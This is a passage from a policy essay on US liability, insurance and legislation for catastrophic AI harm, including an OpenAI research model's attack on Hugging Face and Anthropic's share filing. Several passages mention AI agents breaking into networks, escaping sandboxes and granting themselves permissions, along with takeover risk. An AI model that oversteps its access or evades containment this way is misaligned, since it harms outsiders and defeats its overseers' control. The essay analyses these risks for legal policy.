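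The request addressed a problem Hugging Face had met during the attack. Commercial AI tools refused to process the attackers' code because they could not distinguish an investigation from an intrusion, so the company ran GLM 5.2, an open model, on its own systems. But the $100 million was not an estimate of Hugging Face's loss, and a court could hardly have awarded it as compensation, since most of the benefit would have gone to others.

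OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by 27 July. In early August, Delangue told CNN that the two companies were having "good conversations", but neither had announced an agreement. He added that his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for a long court fight with the largest AI developers. He could ask for things in negotiation that no judge would order, but he could not force OpenAI to agree to them.

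Victims' reluctance to sue also weakens deterrence. If only one victim in four sues, a developer pays for at most a quarter of the harm it causes, even when it could afford the rest.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it can't pay what a court orders. The economist Steven Shavell worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to distinguish a loss equal to its assets from one ten times larger. If *p* is the probability of an accident, *L* the loss and *A* the company's assets, then:

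- expected harm = *p* × *L*
- expected liability = *p* × the smaller of *L* and *A*

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but under strict liability the developer's expected payment is only $50 million, because it can't pay more than its assets. A safeguard that halved the probability would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $25 million in expected payments.

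Negligence law gives a different result because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts consider the safeguard part of reasonable care, installing it removes the developer's entire expected liability of $50 million. The table shows which safeguards the developer would buy if it considered only its own costs.

| Cost of the safeguard | Worth buying for society? | Bought under strict liability? | Bought under negligence? |
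|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $40 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| $200 million | Yes | No | No |
| $600 million | No | No | No |

Shavell's analysis complicates the case for strict liability. Negligence may produce more care than strict liability when a developer couldn't pay for the disaster it might cause. This depends on courts knowing which safeguards are reasonable and on claimants being able to prove that one was missing.

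The largest developers can pay damages for ordinary losses. Anthropic's share-sale filing, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, shows $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. That would cover the losses from any known intrusion many times over.

Anthropic also owes around $450 billion under cloud-computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. If Anthropic went bankrupt, injured outsiders would ordinarily have to share what was left with its other unsecured creditors. Its stock market value would help little, because it depends on profits that investors might no longer expect after a disaster. Small companies that build or deploy agents reach the limit of what they can pay much sooner, and a large company could create the same problem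 by putting its riskiest work in a poorly funded subsidiary.

### Punitive damages for near disasters

Gabriel Weil's 2024 article on catastrophic risk argues for strict liability and proposes a way around the judgment-proof problem, where a developer can't pay for a disaster it causes. When the same fault causes a smaller accident that the developer can pay for, Weil would have courts add punitive damages to account for the risk of the larger one.

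California currently allows punitive damages in tort cases only with clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Weil would drop requirements of this kind, because the purpose is to charge for a risk, whether or not anyone meant harm. In a simple form, the calculation is

**punitive damages = victim's loss × (expected uninsurable harm ÷ expected compensable harm)**

Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's network to finish a task and causes a $5 million loss. Experts estimate that the fault behind it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so the expected uninsurable harm is $1 billion. They also expect the fault to cause about 20 smaller accidents like this one, costing $100 million in total. The expected uninsurable harm is 10 times that total, so the hospital receives $5 million in compensation and 10 times as much, $50 million, in punitive damages.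 If all 20 victims win, the developer pays $1 billion in punitive damages, which equals the expected cost of the disaster.

Weil also wants the award to reflect how closely the two risks are linked. If the precautions that would have protected the hospital would do little to prevent a disaster, the extra damages should be small. In the Hugging Face case, the parties would probably argue mainly about this link. OpenAI could say that the simplest precaution was to remove the impossible exercises, which would not reduce the chance of a future takeover by AI agents. Hugging Face could answer that better monitoring would have stopped its attackers and would also help against far more dangerous ones.

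The proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first. If a model hides its faults until it can do enormous damage, there will be no earlier victims to sue for damages.

#### Constitutional limits

The US Supreme Court limits punitive damages under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it struck down a $2 million punitive award to a man whose new car was worth $4,000 less because it had been repainted, which BMW had concealed. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be valid. The hospital's award is just over that ratio, and a somewhat higher estimate of the risk would put it far above.

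Weil answers that these limits suit awards meant to punish, whereas his would make the developer bear a cost it had imposed on others. The court has also sometimes compared punitive damages with the potential harm. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a $10 million award where the actual loss was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions.

However, the court narrowed this idea in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007). It held that juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and described the relevant potential harm as harm to the claimant. The hospital might have suffered in the larger disaster too, but its share of a $10 trillion loss would be tiny. Weil's reply makes economic sense, but the present court would have to change its approach to accept it. A legislature could avoid the problem by charging developers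 a fee for the risk directly, though that would fall outside tort law.

#### Estimating the risk

No one has good data on how often an AI fault leads to a disaster. The table shows how much the hospital's award depends on that probability.

| Estimated chance of the $10 trillion disaster | Expected uninsurable harm | Punitive damages for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | $500,000 |
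| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $50 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $500 million |

Expert witnesses might defend any of the three rows, and a jury would have to choose among them. Weil accepts that the estimates would be rough, but points out that a regulator would need similar estimates to decide how strict its rules should be, and that refusing to estimate the risk means charging nothing for it. His reply justifies attempting an estimate, but is less persuasive as a defense of an award that could bankrupt a company based on one jury's guess.

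Better estimates of the possible losses would help. Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the government gives insurers hypothetical disaster scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables several cloud platforms, and asks them to estimate the losses. AI Frontiers proposes a similar exercise for AI. This would improve the estimate of *L*, the size of the loss, but the probability of the loss would remain uncertain.

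### How insurance could make developers more careful

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect a developer's tests, refuse to cover a dangerous developer, or charge less when safeguards are in place.

Shavell pointed out that a company that can't pay for a large loss has little reason to insure against it, since the premium would buy protection mostly for other people. The law may therefore have to make insurance compulsory. If the developer with $50 billion in assets had to carry $500 billion of cover, its premium, before the insurer's expenses and profit, would be $500 million without the safeguard that halves the risk and $250 million with it. The $200 million safeguard, which the developer would not buy under either liability rule, would then save it a net $50 million.

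Insurance can encourage developers to adopt a safeguard only if the insurer can see whether it is in place. If the insurer has to charge every developer the same premium, a developer saves nothing by being careful, and insurance could make matters worse.

Insurers may also invest in safety that no single customer would pay for. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the houses next door, which doesn't benefit its owner but does benefit an insurer that covers most of the street. An insurer that covered several AI developers could similarly benefit from research into containing agents, which a single developer might not fund because competitors would copy the results. But insurers compete for customers, and a strict insurer may lose business to a more lenient one.

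### What insurers do now

Many insurers are trying to avoid the risk. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies with regulators in 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The number of filings doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited so far and thinks policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents, which can also apply when an AI agent breaks into a computer system.

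Small differences in wording can determine whether an insurance policy covers a loss. An exclusion of claims "for" AI-generated output is fairly narrow, but an exclusion of claims "arising out of" such output could apply to a loss in which AI played only an incidental part.

AI losses may come all at once, which is one reason for caution. If an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a given year, and the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the customers all use the same model and losses come only from a flaw that hits them all at once, the insurer pays, on average, nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average annual loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second.

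The other reason is that insurers lack reliable records of AI incidents from which to predict future losses, as EconoFact notes. The problem is worse for the most capable models because developers restrict access to them. The insurance broker Gallagher, using Anthropic's Mythos as its example, argues that insurers need to understand how such models behave in practice, which will require better evaluations than they have now.

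AI developers have themselves faced a shortage of insurance. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the amount was disputed, and it may now be out of date. OpenAI was considering "self-insurance", setting aside some of its investors' money for claims, and Anthropic was using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement. Setting money aside makes victims more likely to be paid, but it doesn't bring in an outside insurer to check the company's testing.

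#### Specialist policies and audits

Some insurers now sell AI policies that fill gaps in ordinary insurance, but their terms can exclude cases where an agent does something nobody asked for. According to Bloomberg Law, some policies cover a model only if the customer has listed it in advance and uses it for the stated purpose. Others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain, which could include any large model. One policy form defines AI as a system that uses "human-defined objectives", so an insurer might dispute a claim over an agent that pursued an objective of its own.

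These policies would be a poor fit for an unreleased research model, because its developer may change it every few days and tests it to find out what it does.

Insurers can also make cover depend on an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, publishes a standard for AI agents, has auditors test companies against it, and arranges insurance for those that pass. Deployers can therefore get insurance in return for being audited, whereas a voluntary safety promise gives them nothing in return. However, testing a customer-service agent under ordinary conditions may reveal little about how hundreds of agents will behave together in a hacking exercise.

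Cyber insurance gives some reason to expect progress. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* notes that older policies covered cyber losses without mentioning them. Insurers then added exclusions, and a separate market for cyber cover developed. AI insurance seems to be following the same path, at least for losses small enough for insurers to pay.

### What Anthropic told investors

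Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before a planned public share sale. In a passage quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warns that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". It also warns that it may be unable to buy cover for more ordinary AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

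The filing also covers Anthropic's agents, which can have deep access to a customer's systems and work for days at a time. An agent might delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that customers and users may sue over such acts, and that the caps on liability in Anthropic's contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate". The caps would protect Anthropic even less against claims from outsiders who had not signed a contract.

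Companies have a legal incentive to list every danger they can think of, because investors may sue over one they left out. A warning in a share filing is therefore poor evidence that the event is likely. But some statements in Anthropic's filing describe events that have already happened. Bloomberg Law quotes the company as saying that models have been observed "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions" and giving themselves permissions. If one of its agents later harmed an outsider this way, a claimant could cite the filing to show that Anthropic had foreseen it.

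Anthropic's filing is an unusually concrete example of the judgment-proof problem. In it, the company tells prospective investors that a disaster could cost more than the company and its insurers can pay. Investors can lose only what they paid for their shares, so the rest of the loss would fall on the victims or on taxpayers.

### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not fully cover nuclear power stations. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The present scheme for large commercial reactors has several layers:

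- **Compulsory cover.** The operator must have $500 million of private insurance for each site, which it buys from a pool of insurers.
- **A shared fund.** If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With roughly 95 reactors, this brings the total to about $16 billion.
- **A cap.** The operators owe nothing beyond that total.
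- **Government backing.** Congress has undertaken to consider what more to do for victims if the money runs out, but has promised no particular sum.

After a sufficiently serious nuclear accident, victims don't have to prove that the operator was careless. Operators also pay into a shared fund for damages, which gives each company a financial interest in the safety of the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own institute to inspect members' plants.

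CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop of this kind for AI losses that hit many victims at once and exceed what private insurers can absorb. It proposes doing this in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents, because insurers can't set sensible premiums without one.

The cap would be the most dangerous part of the nuclear scheme to copy, because it makes operators judgment proof by law. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, or nearly 12 times the American total. US operators have other reasons to be careful, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses their reactors, keeps inspectors at the sites and can shut a plant down. No US agency has comparable powers over AI tests. If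 Congress capped AI developers' liability without creating such an agency, it would weaken their financial incentive to prevent the worst accidents without adding another safeguard.

A shared fund would also be less dependable. If six developers replaced the 95 reactors, each would have to contribute about $2.7 billion to raise $16 billion. The largest could afford that in a normal year, but after a disaster all the members might lose revenue just as their payments came due. Anthropic warns in its filing that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

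Insurers also know much more about reactors than about AI models. A reactor stays in one place and keeps much the same design for decades, and engineers can study how often its pumps and valves fail. AI developers replace their models every few months and can run thousands of copies in different countries. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't tell who is running the model or collect a premium from them.

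Courts and insurers would still function after even the worst reactor accident, but no fund could compensate anyone for the "existential risks to humanity" that Anthropic's filing mentions. A developer would have a financial reason to prevent such a catastrophe only if it had to pay before one happened, for example through insurance premiums that fall when it adds safeguards or through Weil's extra damages.

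## Proposed statutes and how they divide the burden

Insurance is one way to make a developer pay for a catastrophic risk in advance. Congress could also let officials stop a dangerous model, or make it easier for people to sue once a model has harmed them. Members have drafted bills for each purpose, but Congress had passed none by early December 2026.

Two of the four main proposals concern compensation. The AI LEAD Act, by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would create a federal product-liability claim. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) groups the CLAIM Act with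 the AI Agent Accountability Act as bills about hacking by AI agents.

The other two proposals would regulate developers directly. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating one of them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms, based on a Reuters report. The other, the FRONTIER Act, by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would make developers of the most powerful models publish safety plans, report incidents and accept audits. The table describes the Act as introduced in July, based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

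| | AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | CLAIM Act (draft) | Senate negotiators' draft | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Developers of any AI system, and deployers in some cases | Developers and operators of AI agents | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for the biggest |
| Which harms | Injury, death, property damage, financial or reputational loss, severe distress | Hacking by agents | Catastrophic risks | 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
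| Standard | Negligence, breach of warranty, or strict liability for a defect | — | A duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophe | Compliance with the Act's rules, plus emergency orders when a catastrophe is imminent |
| Who may sue or enforce | Individuals, classes of individuals, federal and state attorneys general | Injured third parties | Federal government, by blocking a release | Federal attorney general, state attorneys general who opt in, Commerce Secretary |
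| Does compliance protect the developer? | No, but a court may consider it | — | — | It avoids the Act's penalties, with no stated immunity from other claims |
| State law | Gives way only where it conflicts | — | Federal law overrides state AI laws | States may not add duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk |
| Stage reached | Senate Judiciary Committee | Draft released 7 October 2026 | No text published by mid-September 2026 | House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Science Committee |

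### What the AI LEAD Act would give an injured outsider

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), introduced in the U.S. Congress, would remove several obstacles claimants now face. It treats every AI system as a product, which would end the argument over whether ChatGPT is a service. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, which courts often exclude from negligence claims. Its definition of "design" includes a system's unexpected skills or behaviours, so a developer could not easily argue that what the model learned to do was separate from its design. A court could also infer a defect from the kind of incident that occurred, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence cases.

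Hugging Face might still be unable to use the bill against OpenAI. The bill lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue, but it does not list companies, even though its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". A claimant alleging a defective design must also normally show that a safer design was available when the developer sold or distributed the product. Strict liability also depends on the time of sale or distribution, and OpenAI never sold or distributed its research model. The sponsors may not have meant to leave out internal models, since the bill defines a developer broadly enough to include a company that builds a system for its own use, but OpenAI could rely on the wording on sale and distribution.

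A deployer would normally be liable only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. But if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place. A small travel agency could then owe an injured guest everything the developer would have owed. This gives the guest someone to sue, but it moves the loss to a business that may have done nothing wrong and may have little money.

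The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability under it. That could affect terms like the "solely responsible" clause that Dickinson Wright found.

The new rules could apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. National Law Review notes that this raises concerns about due process and fairness. Congress can make civil liability retroactive if it does so clearly, and victims of the 2026 incidents would benefit. But a developer could fairly object that it had no chance to insure against the new liability, and a retroactive rule can't improve the safety of tests already run.

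### Paying afterwards or stopping a model first

Hawley wants AI companies to follow the principle "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He opposes letting the industry help write its own regulations. According to a summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* page, the bill would hold companies accountable for their choices without prescribing how they develop a system. Developers, who know their models better than any official does, could then choose their own safeguards.

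Others want the government to act earlier. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further and would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks, according to Crowell & Moring.

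Shavell compared liability with regulation in a 1984 article. Liability works better when companies know more about a risk than regulators do, and it costs less to administer because courts act only after harm. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the damage or when victims are unlikely to sue. Shavell concluded that society should generally use both. Some of the conditions for each apply to AI developers, who know their systems best but could not pay for a large enough disaster.

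Money can't undo some harms, such as the deaths of 50 people. The AI LEAD Act lets a judge issue an injunction, but only for a violation, and its liability rules require harm to have occurred. An attorney general could therefore use the Act to keep a disaster from happening again, but probably not to prevent the first one.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only if the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

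Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may proceed unless the Secretary stops it, so the government must first learn of the danger. This is weaker than the approval system for new medicines, where a company must wait for permission. The Senate negotiators also propose a power to block, which a company could challenge in federal court. Cruz has said their talks are about biological and nuclear threats, so their bill might do little about agents that break into companies. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to test their models. In September, it was still in dispute who would run those tests.

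Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. The company has some reason to want that check, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A judge could stop officials from misusing the power against a company they disliked, but going to court would take time that might matter in an emergency. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

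The thresholds for emergency action are high. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that none of the incidents developers have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials could act on a risk before any deaths occurred, but they would have struggled to identify such a risk from OpenAI's early warnings in May and June.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules might have helped more. The bill's summary lists loss of control as a reportable incident even if it causes no death or injury, whereas California's SB 53 requires one or the other. If the final text followed the summary, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, and perhaps the earlier escapes. The Commerce Department could then have asked questions in June, although it would have needed staff with the technical knowledge to understand the answers.

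### Whether a safe harbour rewards care or paperwork

The RISE Act, a Senate bill by the Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis, contains a true safe harbour. It would protect developers from liability for AI errors when a doctor, lawyer or other learned professional uses their product at work. In return, a developer would have to publish documents about its model. According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill would also displace state-law claims against a developer with this immunity, except those involving fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside the professional use of the product.

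In a hypothetical case, a developer expects to pay $50 million in damages for harm caused by a model. A $20 million safeguard would halve the expected harm and damages, saving the developer $5 million overall. Now suppose a statute makes the developer immune once it publishes an approved safety plan, which costs $2 million to write. The developer would publish the plan and skip the safeguard. If approval required the safeguard to be in place, the developer would spend $22 million to avoid paying $50 million. The model would be safer, but people it still harmed would have no claim against the developer.

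The effect therefore depends on what the assessor checks. Fathom argues for competing private verifiers who are accountable for results and lose their licences if their work proves inadequate. The FRONTIER Act would license such verifiers and require each of the largest developers to retain one. But Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, worries about conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. At the same December panel, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

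Under the AI LEAD Act, a product that breaks a relevant safety rule counts as defective for the risks the rule addresses. If the product complies, the court may take that into account but can still find a defect. Developers lose some certainty, because they may follow every rule and still be held liable. That seems a reasonable tradeoff while the methods are so immature. If compliance guaranteed immunity, an auditor who had approved OpenAI's short-lived repair of its package service in July could have shielded the company from liability for an environment that didn't work.

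A narrower safe harbour might be easier to defend. It could cover only the risk that an independent assessor had tested, and end as soon as the developer received a warning such as the 27 June alert.

### A bar on state rules or a federal minimum

Congress can preempt, or displace, state law here in two main ways. It can bar states from making their own rules on a subject, or it can set a minimum that states may exceed.

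The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If Congress kept that deadline and barred state rules, New York could no longer require a report within 72 hours. If the 15-day deadline were only a minimum standard, New York could keep its rule, but the federal deadline would override any state's 30-day deadline.

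As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would ban "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in the three areas listed in the table, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, even though these are existing statutes and the ban refers to "new" obligations.

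The Act would leave general state laws in place, along with rules for deployers and users. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, so the Act would not obviously block it. Section 1714.46, which stops a defendant from blaming an autonomous AI, should also remain in force because it doesn't concern transparency, audits or reporting. OpenAI could still argue that a state judge's order for outside audits would impose an obligation that the Act forbids.

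On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that calls instead for a minimum standard, which would let more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

A federal minimum would raise a new question for courts, because one law may be stricter in some ways and looser in others. New York's deadline is short, but its definition of an incident covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. A federal rule might allow 15 days and cover every loss of control. A court could compare the two laws as a whole, or it could keep New York's deadline for the incidents New York covers and apply the federal rule to the rest. Congress should specify which approach it intends so that developers and states don't have to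 litigate the question.

### What a single national rule is worth

Supporters of a single rule say differing state laws are expensive to follow. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the United States fall behind China. Schruers thinks inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most and might drive some services out of a state. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft.

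The concern about small businesses has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act, whose heavier duties apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Those few companies can afford lawyers in several states, and California's and New York's laws are already similar.

A better argument for barring state laws is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a state with a very strict training rule could in effect decide what people in the other 49 can use. Fiefia accepts part of this argument and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, while keeping subjects such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. But the FRONTIER Act might bar much of his own Utah bill, which would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents.

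Opponents of preemption doubt that Congress will keep its rules up to date. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said states had been "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled. Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, also opposed preemption. Both were responding to the June draft, which would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls that draft the best federal framework yet but argues that its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

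Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so states would lose less enforcement power than some of this criticism suggests. They would mainly lose the power to write stricter rules. A federal minimum would let states keep that power and still give developers a common baseline. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would leave states with less reason to add their own.

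Anthropic's position on whether federal law should override state AI laws depends on what Congress offers. It wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", but its own draft federal law would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These positions are consistent only if the draft is strong enough to replace those state laws.

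### The White House's position

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. It cites experts who doubt that US law covers rogue agents. The problems of intent, economic loss and unsold products described in earlier sections are good grounds for their doubt.

The administration has also tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In March the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

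EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, and Butler said the same of the president. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a larger bill, and an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

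The administration's two aims also conflict. Most of the suits against developers rely on state law, and some state AI laws, such as section 1714.46, make suing easier. A president who wants lawsuits to replace regulation would have reason to keep such laws.

### Where the bills stand before January

Every bill Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

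The AI LEAD Act has been in the Senate Judiciary Committee since 29 September 2025, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as "Introduced" at the end of August. Durbin did not seek re-election, so the bill will need a new Democratic sponsor. The bill has some Republican support beyond Hawley. A March discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn contains very similar liability rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

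LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026) records the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July, with no further action by early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte then hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but Trahan was already rewriting it.

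The Senate talks will change most. Democrats won the chamber, so Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published her own framework on the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act. Her framework would require developers to promptly report serious incidents, including loss of control over agents.

Democrats expect to introduce bills on independent testing and may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to a Reuters report summarised in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. A liability bill would therefore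 need Republican votes, and many more of them if Trump vetoed it.

None of the three speakers on the December panel expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. Fiefia plans to bring his Utah bill back in the coming session.
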